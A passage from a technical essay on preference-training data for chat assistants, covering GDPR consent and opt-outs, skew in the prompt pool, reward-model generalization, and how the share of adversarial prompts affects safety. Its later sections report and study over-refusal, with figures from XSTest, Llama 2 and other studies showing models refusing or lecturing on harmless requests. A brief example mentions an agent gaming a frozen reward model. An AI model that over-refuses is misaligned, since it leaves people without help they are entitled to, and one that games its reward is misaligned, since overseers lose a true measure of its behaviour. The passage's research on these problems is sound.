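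Companies that train by default therefore rely on legitimate interest. In King and colleagues' sample, every company that referred to the GDPR claimed this basis. It requires that the company have a lawful interest, that using personal data be necessary to pursue it, and that the rights of the people concerned not outweigh it. Improving an assistant easily qualifies as a lawful interest. Necessity is harder to show for preference prompts, since a developer could pay annotators to write some of them or generate synthetic ones. The developer would have to argue that these substitutes are worse, and the evidence for that is mixed.

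The third condition depends partly on what users expect. Someone who writes to a chatbot about a divorce may expect the company to store the message but not to pay a stranger to compare two replies to it. Clear notice, scrubbing and an easy opt-out all strengthen the company's position. King and colleagues are skeptical that a business case is enough, and point to Clearview AI, which collected facial images without consent and whose claim of legitimate interest European regulators rejected. People choose to write to a chatbot but never chose to deal with Clearview, so the comparison fits better for people whom users mention in their prompts than for the users themselves.

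Data about health, religion, sexual orientation and some other subjects has stronger protection. A company that relies on legitimate interest must also meet a further condition, such as explicit consent, to use this data. This looks like the weakest point in the developers' position, because users disclose such details unpredictably and a filter will miss some of them.

### Objection, erasure and trained models

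A European user can object when a company relies on legitimate interest to use their data, and can, in many circumstances, ask for erasure. The effect depends on when the user acts. Before a prompt enters the pool, the company only has to leave it out. Once raters have ranked four answers to it, deleting the prompt also discards the six pairwise comparisons from that ranking. After training, the prompt may have influenced both a reward model and the policy, and reliably removing that influence could require retraining both.

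Separating conversations from user accounts protects privacy but can make the conversations harder to delete. In *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises to delete a chat within 30 days unless it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it. Raters then cannot see whose conversation they are reading, but the company may be unable to find it when the user asks for its removal. The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous text, but a conversation can still identify its writer after the name is removed. A developer could reduce the conflict between privacy and deletion by keeping the link between prompts and accounts in a separate, restricted file until training starts, then destroying that file.

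Whether erasure rights extend to the model itself depends on whether the model contains personal data. In *Opinion 28/2024*, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Regulators must decide case by case, and a model counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to be able to identify individuals from it or extract their data by querying it. The Board also accepted that legitimate interest can justify training in some cases, and warned that unlawful training can make later use of the model unlawful unless the model is anonymous.

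By this test, two models trained on the same prompts could have different legal status, because some training methods make a model repeat far more personal details than others. A developer who wanted to claim that a model is anonymous would have to run extraction attacks on the finished model, and even if those attacks found nothing, a better attack might still succeed.

Italy's regulator fined OpenAI 15 million euros in December 2024, partly because it found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first establishing an adequate legal basis. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and challenged it. This was one regulator's decision about an early chatbot, and it does not settle whether a company with clearer notices and an opt-out may rely on legitimate interest as its legal basis.

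### The dispute over defaults

Developers argue that real conversations teach models things that other data does not. OpenAI attributes part of its models' improvement to "exposure to real-world problems and data", and tells users that sharing makes the models better at solving their specific problems. Microsoft, quoted by King and colleagues, says more specifically that more diverse conversations help its models understand regional languages, places and cultural references. The mixing of languages in WildChat makes this plausible for preference data.

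King and colleagues object that none of this amounts to consent. They argue that most people never change a default, so a company that trains on chats unless users object is relying on inattention. They call OpenAI's phrase "Improve the model for everyone" an appeal to guilt that presents the company's interest as the public's. They also object that business customers get privacy by default while consumers have to find a setting. They want lawmakers to require an opt-in and companies to filter personal information from chats whether or not a user has agreed to training.

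Real prompts are useful, as the developers argue, but it doesn't follow that companies need them from everyone who fails to object. King and colleagues put the number of ChatGPT users at 700 million in August 2025. If 1% of them opted in and each contributed one prompt, OpenAI would have seven million prompts, which is 70 times the earlier rule of thumb's upper end of 100,000.

A better argument for the opt-out is that it gives a more representative pool than asking for volunteers, who may be unusually enthusiastic about AI or unusually relaxed about privacy. A company could address this without enrolling users by default, by inviting a random sample, paying those who accept, and checking whether they resemble those who decline. This would cost more per prompt, but collecting human comparisons is already expensive.

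### Who is missing from the pool

Opt-outs already distort the pool in the same way, though less severely. Let q(x) be the target distribution and s(x) the chance that someone with request x sends it, as before. Let c(x) be the share of such requests that the developer has permission to use. The pool then has the distribution

$$\mu(x) = \frac{q(x)\,s(x)\,c(x)}{\sum_{x'} q(x')\,s(x')\,c(x')}$$

If c(x) is the same for every kind of request, it cancels out, and opt-outs shrink the pool without changing its mix of requests. The mix changes when people keep some subjects private more often than others, for example by using a temporary chat to ask about a rash.

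Excluding business accounts probably has a larger effect, because it removes most of the requests from some occupations. Suppose questions about contracts make up 4% of all requests, and three-quarters of them come from business accounts, compared with 30% of other requests. After the exclusion, contract questions make up about 1.5% of the pool (0.010/0.682). Reweighting can restore the 4%, but the remaining questions will come mostly from tenants and freelancers instead of company lawyers.

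Age limits have a similar effect. In 2025 Anthropic did not accept users under 18, Microsoft did not train on their chats, and Google trained on chats from teenagers only if they opted in. Prompts collected under these rules will include less schoolwork than an assistant open to teenagers receives.

The exceptions to opt-outs skew the pool in other ways. Daybreak sessions remain available for training, so among people who have opted out, c(x) is higher for cybersecurity than for other subjects. Their other new chats enter the pool only when they click a feedback button. If they have 20,000 such chats and rate 1% of them, 200 will enter the pool. All 200 will be chats that pleased or annoyed them enough to react, so their routine requests will be missing.

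King and colleagues studied policies, not conversations, so they could not measure any of this skew. OpenAI's pages on data controls and model improvement do not give an opt-out rate. That single number would already be informative. If a fraction e of all requests is unavailable and a category makes up a share m of the rest, its true share among all requests must lie between

$$(1-e)\,m \quad\text{and}\quad (1-e)\,m + e$$

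If 10% of requests are unavailable and health makes up 6% of the rest, health's share of all requests is between 5.4% and 15.4%. If only 1% of requests are available, as might happen under an opt-in, that share could be almost anything, so an opt-in pool would need a separate check.

A company could reduce these limits without training on the excluded conversations or showing them to anyone. It could use an automatic classifier to label the tasks in them and report only totals, with noise added to protect rare requests, then compare these totals with the pool. This would still involve processing conversations from users who opted out of training, so the company would need a legal basis and should tell users. A voluntary survey of people who opted out would avoid that problem but miss those who also decline surveys.

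## How a skewed prompt mix changes a model

If privacy settings and account rules cut contract questions from 4% of the pool to 1.5%, the finished assistant may still handle contracts well, because it may learn what it needs from other prompts. Its performance also depends heavily on how well the reward model scores answers to the kinds of questions that raters seldom saw.

### How little a rare category counts

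Grouping the comparisons by category turns the reward model's loss into

$$L = \sum_c \mu(c)\,\bar{\ell}_c$$

so that each category's average loss counts in proportion to its share of the pool. Error rates split the same way. Suppose extraction makes up 2% of the comparisons, and the reward model picks the wrong answer in 30% of those. Halving that error rate lowers the overall rate by 0.02 × 15, or 0.3 percentage points. In a category with half of the comparisons, going from 25% to 24.4% achieves as much.

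A category's weight matters when the model can't reduce the loss in one category without increasing it in another. If the model could adjust its scores for extraction without affecting any others, minimizing the total loss would also minimize the loss in every category, however small its weight.

Suppose extraction prompts make up 2% of comparisons. The longer answer wins only 20% of these, because people who ask for a list of dates want just the dates, but it wins 70% of the rest. A reward model with a single rule about length will favor longer answers and be right 69% of the time overall, but only 20% of the time on extraction. Learning a separate rule for extraction would raise its accuracy there to 80%, but would raise its overall accuracy only to 70.2%.

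A large reward model can learn such exceptions if it has enough examples, but the developer also has to notice the improvement. Developers often choose between versions of a model by their average scores. OpenAI, for instance, chose the supervised model for InstructGPT by its reward-model score on the validation set. Two versions usually differ on many kinds of prompt at once, and in a test set of 1,000 comparisons those other differences can easily hide a gain of 1.2 points.

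Testing extraction separately is much cheaper than enlarging the whole test set. About 120 extraction comparisons give a roughly 80% chance of detecting a drop in the error rate from 30% to 15%. At $2 to $5 each, they cost $240 to $600. A random sample would need about 6,000 comparisons to include 120 from extraction, and would cost $12,000 to $30,000.

### When skills transfer

The effect of a single small training step shows how much a rare category depends on the others. Let g with the subscript c be the gradient of category c's loss, meaning the direction in which a change to the model's parameters raises that loss fastest. A step of size η moves the parameters against the weighted average of all the gradients. The loss on a rare category r then changes by about

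$$\Delta\bar{\ell}_r \approx -\eta\Big[\mu(r)\,\lVert g_r\rVert^2 + \sum_{c\neq r}\mu(c)\; g_r\cdot g_c\Big]$$

The term with the squared length comes from the category's own prompts, and the sum comes from the other categories' prompts. Suppose all the gradients have length 1 and the rare category has 2% of the prompts. Its own prompts contribute 0.02. If the other gradients point in a similar direction to the rare category's, with a cosine of 0.3, they contribute 0.29, nearly 15 times as much. But if they are slightly opposed to it, with a cosine of −0.05, they contribute −0.049, and the model gets worse at the rare category even though the training data includes examples of it.

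*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT could summarize code, answer questions about it, and sometimes follow instructions in languages other than English, though code and those languages were a tiny part of its fine-tuning data. GPT-3, the model it was fine-tuned from, had presumably learned about both from its original training text. It only had to learn to treat a message as an instruction, and it could learn that from almost any prompt.

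InstructGPT did worse when a question contained a false premise, sometimes accepting it as true. The researchers suspected that too few training prompts contained false premises. The other prompts, where going along with what the user says is usually right, probably made this worse. These observations come from individual examples, so they do not show how often either kind of transfer occurs.

The model also hedged too much on simple questions. The researchers attributed this partly to their instructions, which told labelers to reward humility about uncertain answers. They thought adversarial prompts could greatly reduce both faults. This seems doubtful for hedging unless the instructions change too, since labelers would apply the same standard to the new prompts.

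A narrow mix can also damage skills the model already has. After reinforcement learning on customers' prompts, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public language tests. OpenAI reduced the losses by also training the model on the kind of text GPT-3 had learned from, and labelers liked the answers just as much. Adding this text worked better than increasing the penalty for drifting from the starting model, but InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading-comprehension tests. Raters didn't have to judge the added text, so a developer can protect some skills this way without paying for more comparisons.

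### Reward models on unfamiliar prompts

During optimization, the reward model also scores answers to prompts that no rater has seen. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) warned that machine learning models usually make meaningful predictions only on inputs like their training data. In one of its examples, researchers used a frozen reward model to train a new agent to play an Atari game. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its score in the game collapsed.

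In that example, the game stayed the same but the agent's behavior changed. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) calls this problem response shift and distinguishes it from prompt shift, in which the questions differ from those in the training data. Prompt shift occurs when a developer trains a reward model on one subject and then has it label answers on another, so that ρ differs from μ in the notation used here. The two shifts need different remedies because fresh answers to old prompts can correct for a changed policy but provide no information about new subjects.

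*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) also varies prompts and answers separately, including by language. On familiar prompts and answers, its reward model chose the preferred answer 72.3% of the time, with a calibration error (the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy) of 14.53 percentage points. If the gap was all overconfidence, the model was about 87% confident on average but right 72% of the time. The 2018 paper suggests detecting unfamiliar inputs and passing them to a person. A model this poorly calibrated on familiar prompts would probably need a separate detector, because its own confidence is unreliable.

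Accuracy on held-out comparisons can hide the problem. Suppose a reward model is right 75% of the time on everyday prompts and 55% of the time on legal ones. If legal prompts make up 2% of the rated prompts, its measured accuracy is 74.6%. To make up for the shortage, the developer adds unrated legal prompts until they are 20% of the prompts used for optimization. The reward model's accuracy on that mix is 71%, which may look acceptable, but on a fifth of the prompts the policy learns from scores that are little better than chance. Adding unrated prompts to correct a skewed mix can therefore make the assistant worse at the subject the developer wanted to improve.

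Conversely, a reward model can have strong preferences on a subject that the optimization prompts never raise. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, tested the reward model for Starling, an open chatbot trained on GPT-4's feedback. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. On average, it ranked the United States above 99.4% of the others. For the countries in Gallup's opinion polls, its ranking correlated at 0.93 with Americans' views in 2017 and at 0.85 with their views in 2023.

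Yet Starling itself ranked the countries much as its base model did. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the reward model has little influence on questions unlike those in preference training. This is plausible, but they did not test it by adding questions about countries. The penalty for drifting from the starting model could also explain the result. The study measured Starling's views by the probability it assigned to prepared sentences, so the answers it would write might differ more from the base model's.

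### Academic tasks and customers' prompts

OpenAI compared its own training data with two collections of academic tasks, FLAN and T0, which turn existing research datasets into instructions. It fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection. Labelers then rated the models' answers to API prompts on a 1-to-7 scale.

Both models did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt. Both did worse than the model OpenAI had fine-tuned on its own supervised data, which contained 12,725 training prompts. Training on nearly 80 times as many examples did not make up for the difference in tasks.

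The researchers explain that academic datasets favor tasks with easily scored answers, such as classification, while about 57% of the API prompts asked for open-ended writing or ideas. A model trained on thousands of one-word labels will not learn from them how to structure an email. The prompts probably account for part of the gap, but the answers and raters also differed. Labelers wrote the example answers for OpenAI's own model, and labelers judged the results, so that model had learned from people whose instructions and tastes were similar to the judges'.

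The comparison is also weaker evidence for using customers' prompts than it first appears, because labelers wrote 89% of the prompts in OpenAI's supervised data. It shows that a varied set of written requests can prepare a model for customers much better than academic tasks can. To isolate the effect of the prompts, OpenAI would have needed to have labelers write new answers to a sample of FLAN's prompts in their usual style.

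### Training on Chatbot Arena's prompts

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard based on votes from the LMSYS comparison site, Singh, Nan and colleagues tested a gradual change in the mix. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Cohere model three times with the same amount of training, changing only the share of data from Arena battles. The rest of the data came from Cohere's own mix of instruction following, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

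GPT-4o then compared each model's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard. The researchers also tested the models on MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

| Arena data in the mix | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate with 70% Arena data is 112% higher than with none, and most of that gain came from the first 30%. The researchers warn that developers with more access to Arena's data could overfit to its leaderboard.

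LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, correctly points out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge and no human votes, so the experiment did not measure a gain on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard and the leaderboard, but that figure describes how the benchmark ranks different models and may not hold for a model trained specifically on this kind of question. Their NeurIPS abstract describes the 112% as a gain on Arena-Hard.

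The objection matters less for the question of prompt mix, since Arena-Hard's questions came from the site's visitors. A bigger problem is that the Arena samples supplied answers as well as prompts. If those answers had a style that GPT-4o rates highly, the win rate could have risen on any set of open-ended questions. MMLU scores can't show whether this happened, because multiple-choice questions leave little room for style. The scores also fell and then partly recovered, so they are weak evidence that Arena data harms other skills. Testing the same three models on open-ended questions from another source would have been more useful.

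Repetition may also have contributed. In a separate sample of the site's traffic, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, so some training prompts may have closely resembled test questions. The site's mix of prompts was also distinctive. In a sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions concerned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

That mix also changed quickly. Russian prompts rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, while Chinese prompts fell from 16.4% in March 2024 to 6.2% in January 2025. A set of 10,000 prompts used to train a reward model would have included about 100 in Russian if collected in April 2023, and about 1,570 if collected in December 2024. A pool that matches its target when the developer collects it can therefore be badly skewed a year and a half later.

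To train the open model Gemma 2, Google used the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M but discarded its answers, and a larger model wrote most of the new ones (*Gemma 2*, 2024). Google used the same prompts for supervised fine-tuning and for optimizing the policy, so they affected both stages of training, even if raters never compared answers to any of them.

The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 scored 1218 on Chatbot Arena, ahead of the much larger Llama 3 70B at 1206. A 12-point lead means winning about 52% of battles, so the two models were close. The LMSYS prompts in Gemma 2's training data may have helped, since they came from the site where people then judged the model. But Google also used a new reward model, trained more for conversation, and averaged several versions of the policy. Google did not report training a version without the LMSYS prompts, so its report doesn't show how much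 they contributed to the score.

### Languages, dialects and opinions

A skewed mix may mainly affect people the developer did not have in mind. Ryan and colleagues compared open chat models with their base models and, where possible, with versions that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training.

Their clearest evidence about the data concerns languages. The developers of Tülu 2 intended its supervised data to be in English, but 13.1% of it was in other languages. More than four-fifths of that came from ShareGPT. After training, Tülu 2 did better on a reading-comprehension test in all nine languages tested, and on a test of finding answers in a passage in six of the nine.

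Zephyr, another open model, was trained on UltraChat, which is 99.9% English. It became significantly worse in six languages on the test of finding answers. Tülu 2 and Zephyr have different base models, which could explain some of the difference in their results. But Starling has the same base model as Zephyr, and it improved in most languages after training on a mix that included ShareGPT and Open Assistant. This makes the language mix a more convincing explanation. The non-English prompts had answers in the same languages, though, so these results can't show whether Korean prompts with English answers would have helped as much.

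That explanation doesn't fully account for the Bengali results. Tülu 2's data contained only 71 Bengali examples among about 1.3 million, and UltraChat had none. All four chat models got worse at finding answers in Bengali passages, by 0.8% to 12.7%. Ryan and colleagues blame the shortage of Bengali data. However, Tülu 2 improved on the Bengali reading-comprehension test, where it only had to choose a letter. Training in other languages may have helped it understand Bengali questions without teaching it to write Bengali answers.

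For English dialects, the researchers used transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word without using certain obvious words. The model had to guess the word. Before fine-tuning, Mistral guessed correctly about 8% of the time for American, Indian and Nigerian speakers alike. Supervised fine-tuning raised its accuracy for all three groups, but by different amounts:

| Speakers | Gain with Zephyr's supervised data | Gain with Starling's supervised data |
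|---|---|---|
| American | 29.3 points | 36.3 points |
| Nigerian | 20.3 points | 27.9 points |
| Indian | 15.2 points | 20.3 points |

Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about one point to as much as 17.1 points. Preference training had a much smaller effect, although Zephyr improved significantly for American speakers.

Ryan and colleagues conclude that alignment increases the disparity, but their results may instead reveal one that already existed. A model that gets 92% of guesses wrong may not understand the task, so its score cannot show whether it understands American speakers better. Once fine-tuning teaches it the task, differences that come from its original training text become visible. The researchers did not count dialects in the fine-tuning prompts, so the experiment cannot show that a more varied set would have closed the gap.

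The models' answers to opinion questions changed in a similar direction. The researchers used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered, and measured how closely each model's answers matched each country's. Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion, but its chat version's answers were 3.5 points closer to American opinion. Its lean toward American over Jordanian opinion grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points, and over Chinese opinion from 1.4 to 3.1. The other models showed similar trends.

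The preferences of Meta's raters cannot explain the whole pattern, because GPT-4 supplied the feedback for the other chat models. But GPT-4 may have similar preferences, and the example answers in the supervised data could have had the same effect. Ryan and colleagues studied finished models and acknowledge that they could not test individual changes to the training. Their results show developers where to look for harm from a skewed mix, but not how much of that harm better prompts would prevent.

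### Where a model's stances come from

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested models during training instead of comparing finished ones. They fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on either WildChat or Alpaca, and at intervals asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Its labels matched those of two of the researchers on 92% of a sample of 100 answers.

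On immigration, training on WildChat raised the three-billion-parameter Llama model's average probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. That probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts were similar to the leanings of the datasets themselves, as 72.3% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

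Bhatia and colleagues point to WildChat's answers, rather than its real users' prompts, to explain why models trained on it are neutral. The answers came from OpenAI's models, and GPT-3.5 tended to avoid taking sides. The prompts may still matter, since a request for a speech in favor of immigration will usually get a supportive answer from any model. Fine-tuning on WildChat's prompts with new answers, which the WILDCHAT-50M collection provides, would separate the effect of the prompts from that of the answers.

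This result concerns supervised fine-tuning. The researchers found "minimal to no value drift" when they continued with preference training on UltraFeedback or Anthropic's 2022 data, but their figures vary more than this suggests. After training on UltraFeedback, the probability of a supportive answer on climate change rose by 0.01 with DPO, 0.20 with PPO, and 0.27 with SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. The PPO and SimPO increases are larger than Alpaca's effect on answers about immigration.

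The researchers suspected that preference training usually changes little because the preferred and rejected answers tend to take the same stance. To test this, they took 9,453 prompts from the two preference datasets and had a Qwen model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each. They then made two versions of the data, one that always labeled the supportive answer as preferred and one that always labeled the opposing answer as preferred.

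DPO raised the smaller Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53 when supportive answers were preferred. PPO changed it by at most 0.02 in either version, probably because its penalty kept the model close to its starting point. Both versions used the same prompts and answers and differed only in which answers were preferred, a choice raters would normally make. At least with DPO, that choice can change a model's stance a great deal even when the prompt mix stays the same.

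It also suggests that adding prompts has limits. If the policy gives two neutral answers to every question about immigration, another thousand such questions will mostly show which neutral answer people find clearer. A developer who wants to learn raters' views on immigration also needs answers that take different positions.

### Changing only the prompts

Liu and colleagues compared prompts from two logs that differed in many kinds of request, and *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* varied only the difficulty of the problems. Neither experiment changed the share of one category while keeping everything else the same.

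A developer could do this by training four reward models on 10,000 comparisons each, using the same policy to generate the answers and the same raters to choose between them. Two of the training sets would include 200 extraction prompts, and the other two would include 1,000. Within each pair, the developer would weight the comparisons so that extraction counted for 2% of the loss in one model and 10% in the other.

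If accuracy on extraction rises with the weight even with only 200 prompts, reweighting is enough. If it rises only with the number of prompts, the developer has to collect more prompts. If all four models do equally well, the skill transfers from other categories and the shortage does little harm. The extra 800 comparisons would cost $1,600 to $4,000, and a few hundred more comparisons would test the results.

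The developer could then keep the best of these reward models fixed, raise the share of extraction prompts used in optimization, and collect new human comparisons to check whether the policy's answers had improved. If reward scores rise but people do not prefer the new answers, the developer needs more rated extraction prompts before optimizing on any more unrated ones.

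## The share of adversarial prompts and over-refusal

An assistant trained on many adversarial prompts may start to refuse harmless requests that resemble them. Developers call this over-refusal.

### How refusal becomes a shortcut

Suppose 1,000 comparisons in a pool have the word "kill" in the prompt, and each pairs a helpful answer with a refusal. In 950 of them the user wants help with violence, and the refusal wins. In the other 50 the user wants to kill a frozen program or the weeds in a garden, and the helpful answer wins. The reward model can then learn to score refusals higher whenever the prompt contains the word. If it uses no other information, and refusals win a share m of these comparisons, the score gap that minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss is

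$$d = \log\frac{m}{1-m}$$

When m is 0.95, a refusal scores about 2.9 points higher than a helpful answer, even when the question is about weeds. This crude rule is right 95% of the time and has an average loss of about 0.20, so learning to distinguish questions about weeds from questions about people can reduce the average loss by at most that amount.

If 500 of the 1,000 prompts are borderline, the gap is zero and the loss rises to 0.69. Using the rest of the sentence then lowers the loss by about three and a half times as much. If none are borderline, no comparison penalizes the shortcut.

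Adding another 100,000 ordinary prompts about recipes and spreadsheets doesn't fix this, because they don't contain the word and so leave m unchanged. They also shrink the weight of these 1,000 comparisons in the total loss, so learning the exceptions reduces that loss by an even smaller fraction.

Real models use far more than single words, but something similar happens in supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) examines training on toxic prompts paired with refusals, and estimates how strongly a training step on one prompt affects the answers to others. Throughout training, toxic prompts had a particularly strong effect on the answers to harmless prompts that resembled them. Refusals also spread to normal prompts, with a probability of about 10% in the early and middle phases. The similarity estimates used only 25 prompts of each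 kind, so they are more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for measuring its size.

### Measuring over-refusal with XSTest

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones for *XSTest*. The ten types of question include words with two meanings, figures of speech, video games, definitions and historical events. They also edited the questions slightly to produce 200 unsafe counterparts, for example by changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". Without the unsafe prompts, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

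The answers were classified by hand. An answer counted as a partial refusal if it both declined and helped, for example by calling it unsafe to kill time at an airport and then suggesting ways to pass the time. Some models ran with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation.

| Model | Safe prompts fully refused | Safe prompts partly refused | Unsafe prompts fully refused |
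|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

Röttger and colleagues attribute the false refusals to lexical overfitting, meaning the models react to certain words instead of the whole question. They suspect that words like "killing" appeared mostly in unsafe contexts in Llama 2's safety data, but they couldn't check because Meta hasn't published it.

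A simple word rule doesn't explain some of their results. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in safe contexts such as games, even though it mostly identified the context. Asked about killing someone in *Call of Duty*, it declined to advise on this "whether in a video game or in real life". It hadn't learned that a game changes the right answer, so including borderline prompts set in games should help with this too.

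The system prompt also affects how often a model refuses. Removing it cut Llama 2's full refusals from 38% to 14% with no change in the training data, so a developer can't infer the effect of a prompt mix from a finished product's refusal rate alone.

These percentages also don't measure how often models refuse real users. The questions are short, in English, and deliberately difficult, and some are contrived, such as a request for James Bond's social security number. GPT-4 fully refused more than half of the safe questions about fictional characters' private details, but few people need that information.

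Using a program to count refusals adds another source of error. A program that looked for phrases such as "I'm sorry" found refusals in 13.2% of GPT-4's answers to safe prompts, while the researchers found 8.4%, including partial refusals. One answer that the program wrongly counted as a refusal began with condolences for a dead hamster.

### Anthropic's two kinds of preference data

The clearest evidence from preference training comes from Anthropic's 2022 paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It describes reward models trained on about 42,000 comparisons each, with the share of harmlessness data rising from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. A model trained only on helpfulness data did far worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and the reverse was also true. Scores below chance mean the models had learned the opposite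 preference, because the preferred response tends to be detailed compliance in helpfulness data and refusal in harmlessness data.

Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data did well on both. The researchers suggest that these models may first classify the request and then score the answer accordingly. The exact mix mattered less for larger models, perhaps because they were better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. Raising the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

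A reward model can do well on both kinds of data and still have the refusal shortcut. The test comparisons came from the same two collections as the training data. If those collections contain few borderline prompts, a model that classifies requests by alarming words will pass both tests.

The policies from an earlier stage of the project over-refused. They gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive; for example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Their answers to adversarial prompts scored near the top of the range in the harmlessness data, while their helpfulness scores could still rise. The researchers concluded that they had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, partly because their data rewarded bare refusals.

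They partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. This seems to have changed only the optimization mix ρ, not the prompts that raters had judged. A reward model with the shortcut would still give higher scores to refusals of sensitive questions, but the policy would be trained on such questions less often. That may explain why the change only partly worked.

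### Adding safety data in steps

Meta tested the share of safety data more directly for Llama 2. Touvron and colleagues kept about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety samples. With all the safety samples included, safety data made up a tenth of the total. They followed their recipe for supervised fine-tuning, so the test is best read as evidence about imitation, although they present it as part of their work on preference training.

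Safety improved greatly as they added data, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. They measured both with reward models and did not give the share of answers that broke the safety rules at each step. A separate classifier counted false refusals:

| Test prompts | Lowest false-refusal rate | Highest false-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary helpfulness prompts | 0.006% (1 refusal) | 0.05% (8 refusals) |
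| 210 borderline prompts | 15% | 27% |

The model falsely refused only eight of roughly 16,000 ordinary prompts, but it refused more than a quarter of the borderline set. A developer who tested only ordinary prompts would have had little warning of this.

Even the lowest refusal rate on borderline prompts was 15%, so much of the over-refusal may have come from something other than the added safety data, possibly from refusals among the helpfulness samples.

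One of Meta's examples suggests that the safety reward model had the shortcut too. In it, the user asks what "sex in a pan", a food, tastes like. When trained with little or no safety data, the assistant described a dish, though not accurately. With more safety data, it treated the question as sexual, and with all of the data, it lectured the user about safe behavior with kitchenware. The safety reward model scored the description of a dish 0.53 and the lecture 0.92. One example isn't enough to tell how common this was, but if the reward model favored refusals in general, part of the measured gain in safety is just an increase in refusals.

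Smaller experiments show a similar pattern. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) used only supervised fine-tuning and added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions. GPT-3.5 turned questions from Anthropic's red-team data into instructions and wrote safe answers to them, most of which were refusals.

Between 500 and 1,000 safety examples, or roughly 2% to 5% of the mix, were enough to make the models much less harmful. With 2,000 examples, about 9% of the mix, the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave exaggerated safety responses to more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest. This problem again did not show up on general benchmarks. The model's AlpacaEval win rate was 30% with no safety examples and 33% with 2,000.

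With its largest safety share, also about a tenth, Llama 2 refused 27% of Meta's borderline prompts. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the tests, models and example answers all differ, but they suggest that no particular share is safe in general. Bianchi and colleagues varied only the number of harmful prompts and didn't add borderline ones, so we can't tell from their results whether 2,000 safety examples would still be too many in a better-balanced mix.

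The phrasing of the training prompts also affected what the models refused. Models trained on harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on instructions like "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house". A model can therefore refuse a harmless request that resembles the harmful prompts in its training data and comply with a harmful request that is phrased differently.

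### Choosing the ratio

For Llama 3, Meta found that the right ratio of adversarial, borderline and helpful prompts varied with model size. This fits Anthropic's finding that larger reward models are less sensitive to the mix. A ratio tuned on a small model may therefore not suit a large one.

Adding borderline prompts is the obvious way to keep a large adversarial share without strengthening the shortcut. Röttger and colleagues recommend contrasting examples because such examples have reduced lexical overfitting in other language tasks. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) applies the idea to refusals by replacing general harmless instructions with ones that match the triggers in the harmful data. The method covers supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, but not human preference comparisons.

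The case for a large adversarial share is that some harms are rare but severe. Attackers also copy what works, as the jailbreaks in WildChat show, so a weakness that appears in one test prompt in a thousand can lead to many harmful answers. Röttger and colleagues consider some over-refusal acceptable if it makes a model much safer on unsafe prompts. They note that a developer might want the assistant to refuse even harmless questions about staging a massacre for a television show, since otherwise anyone could get dangerous instructions by mentioning a script. In that case, adding borderline prompts where the preferred response fulfills the fictional request would create this loophole.

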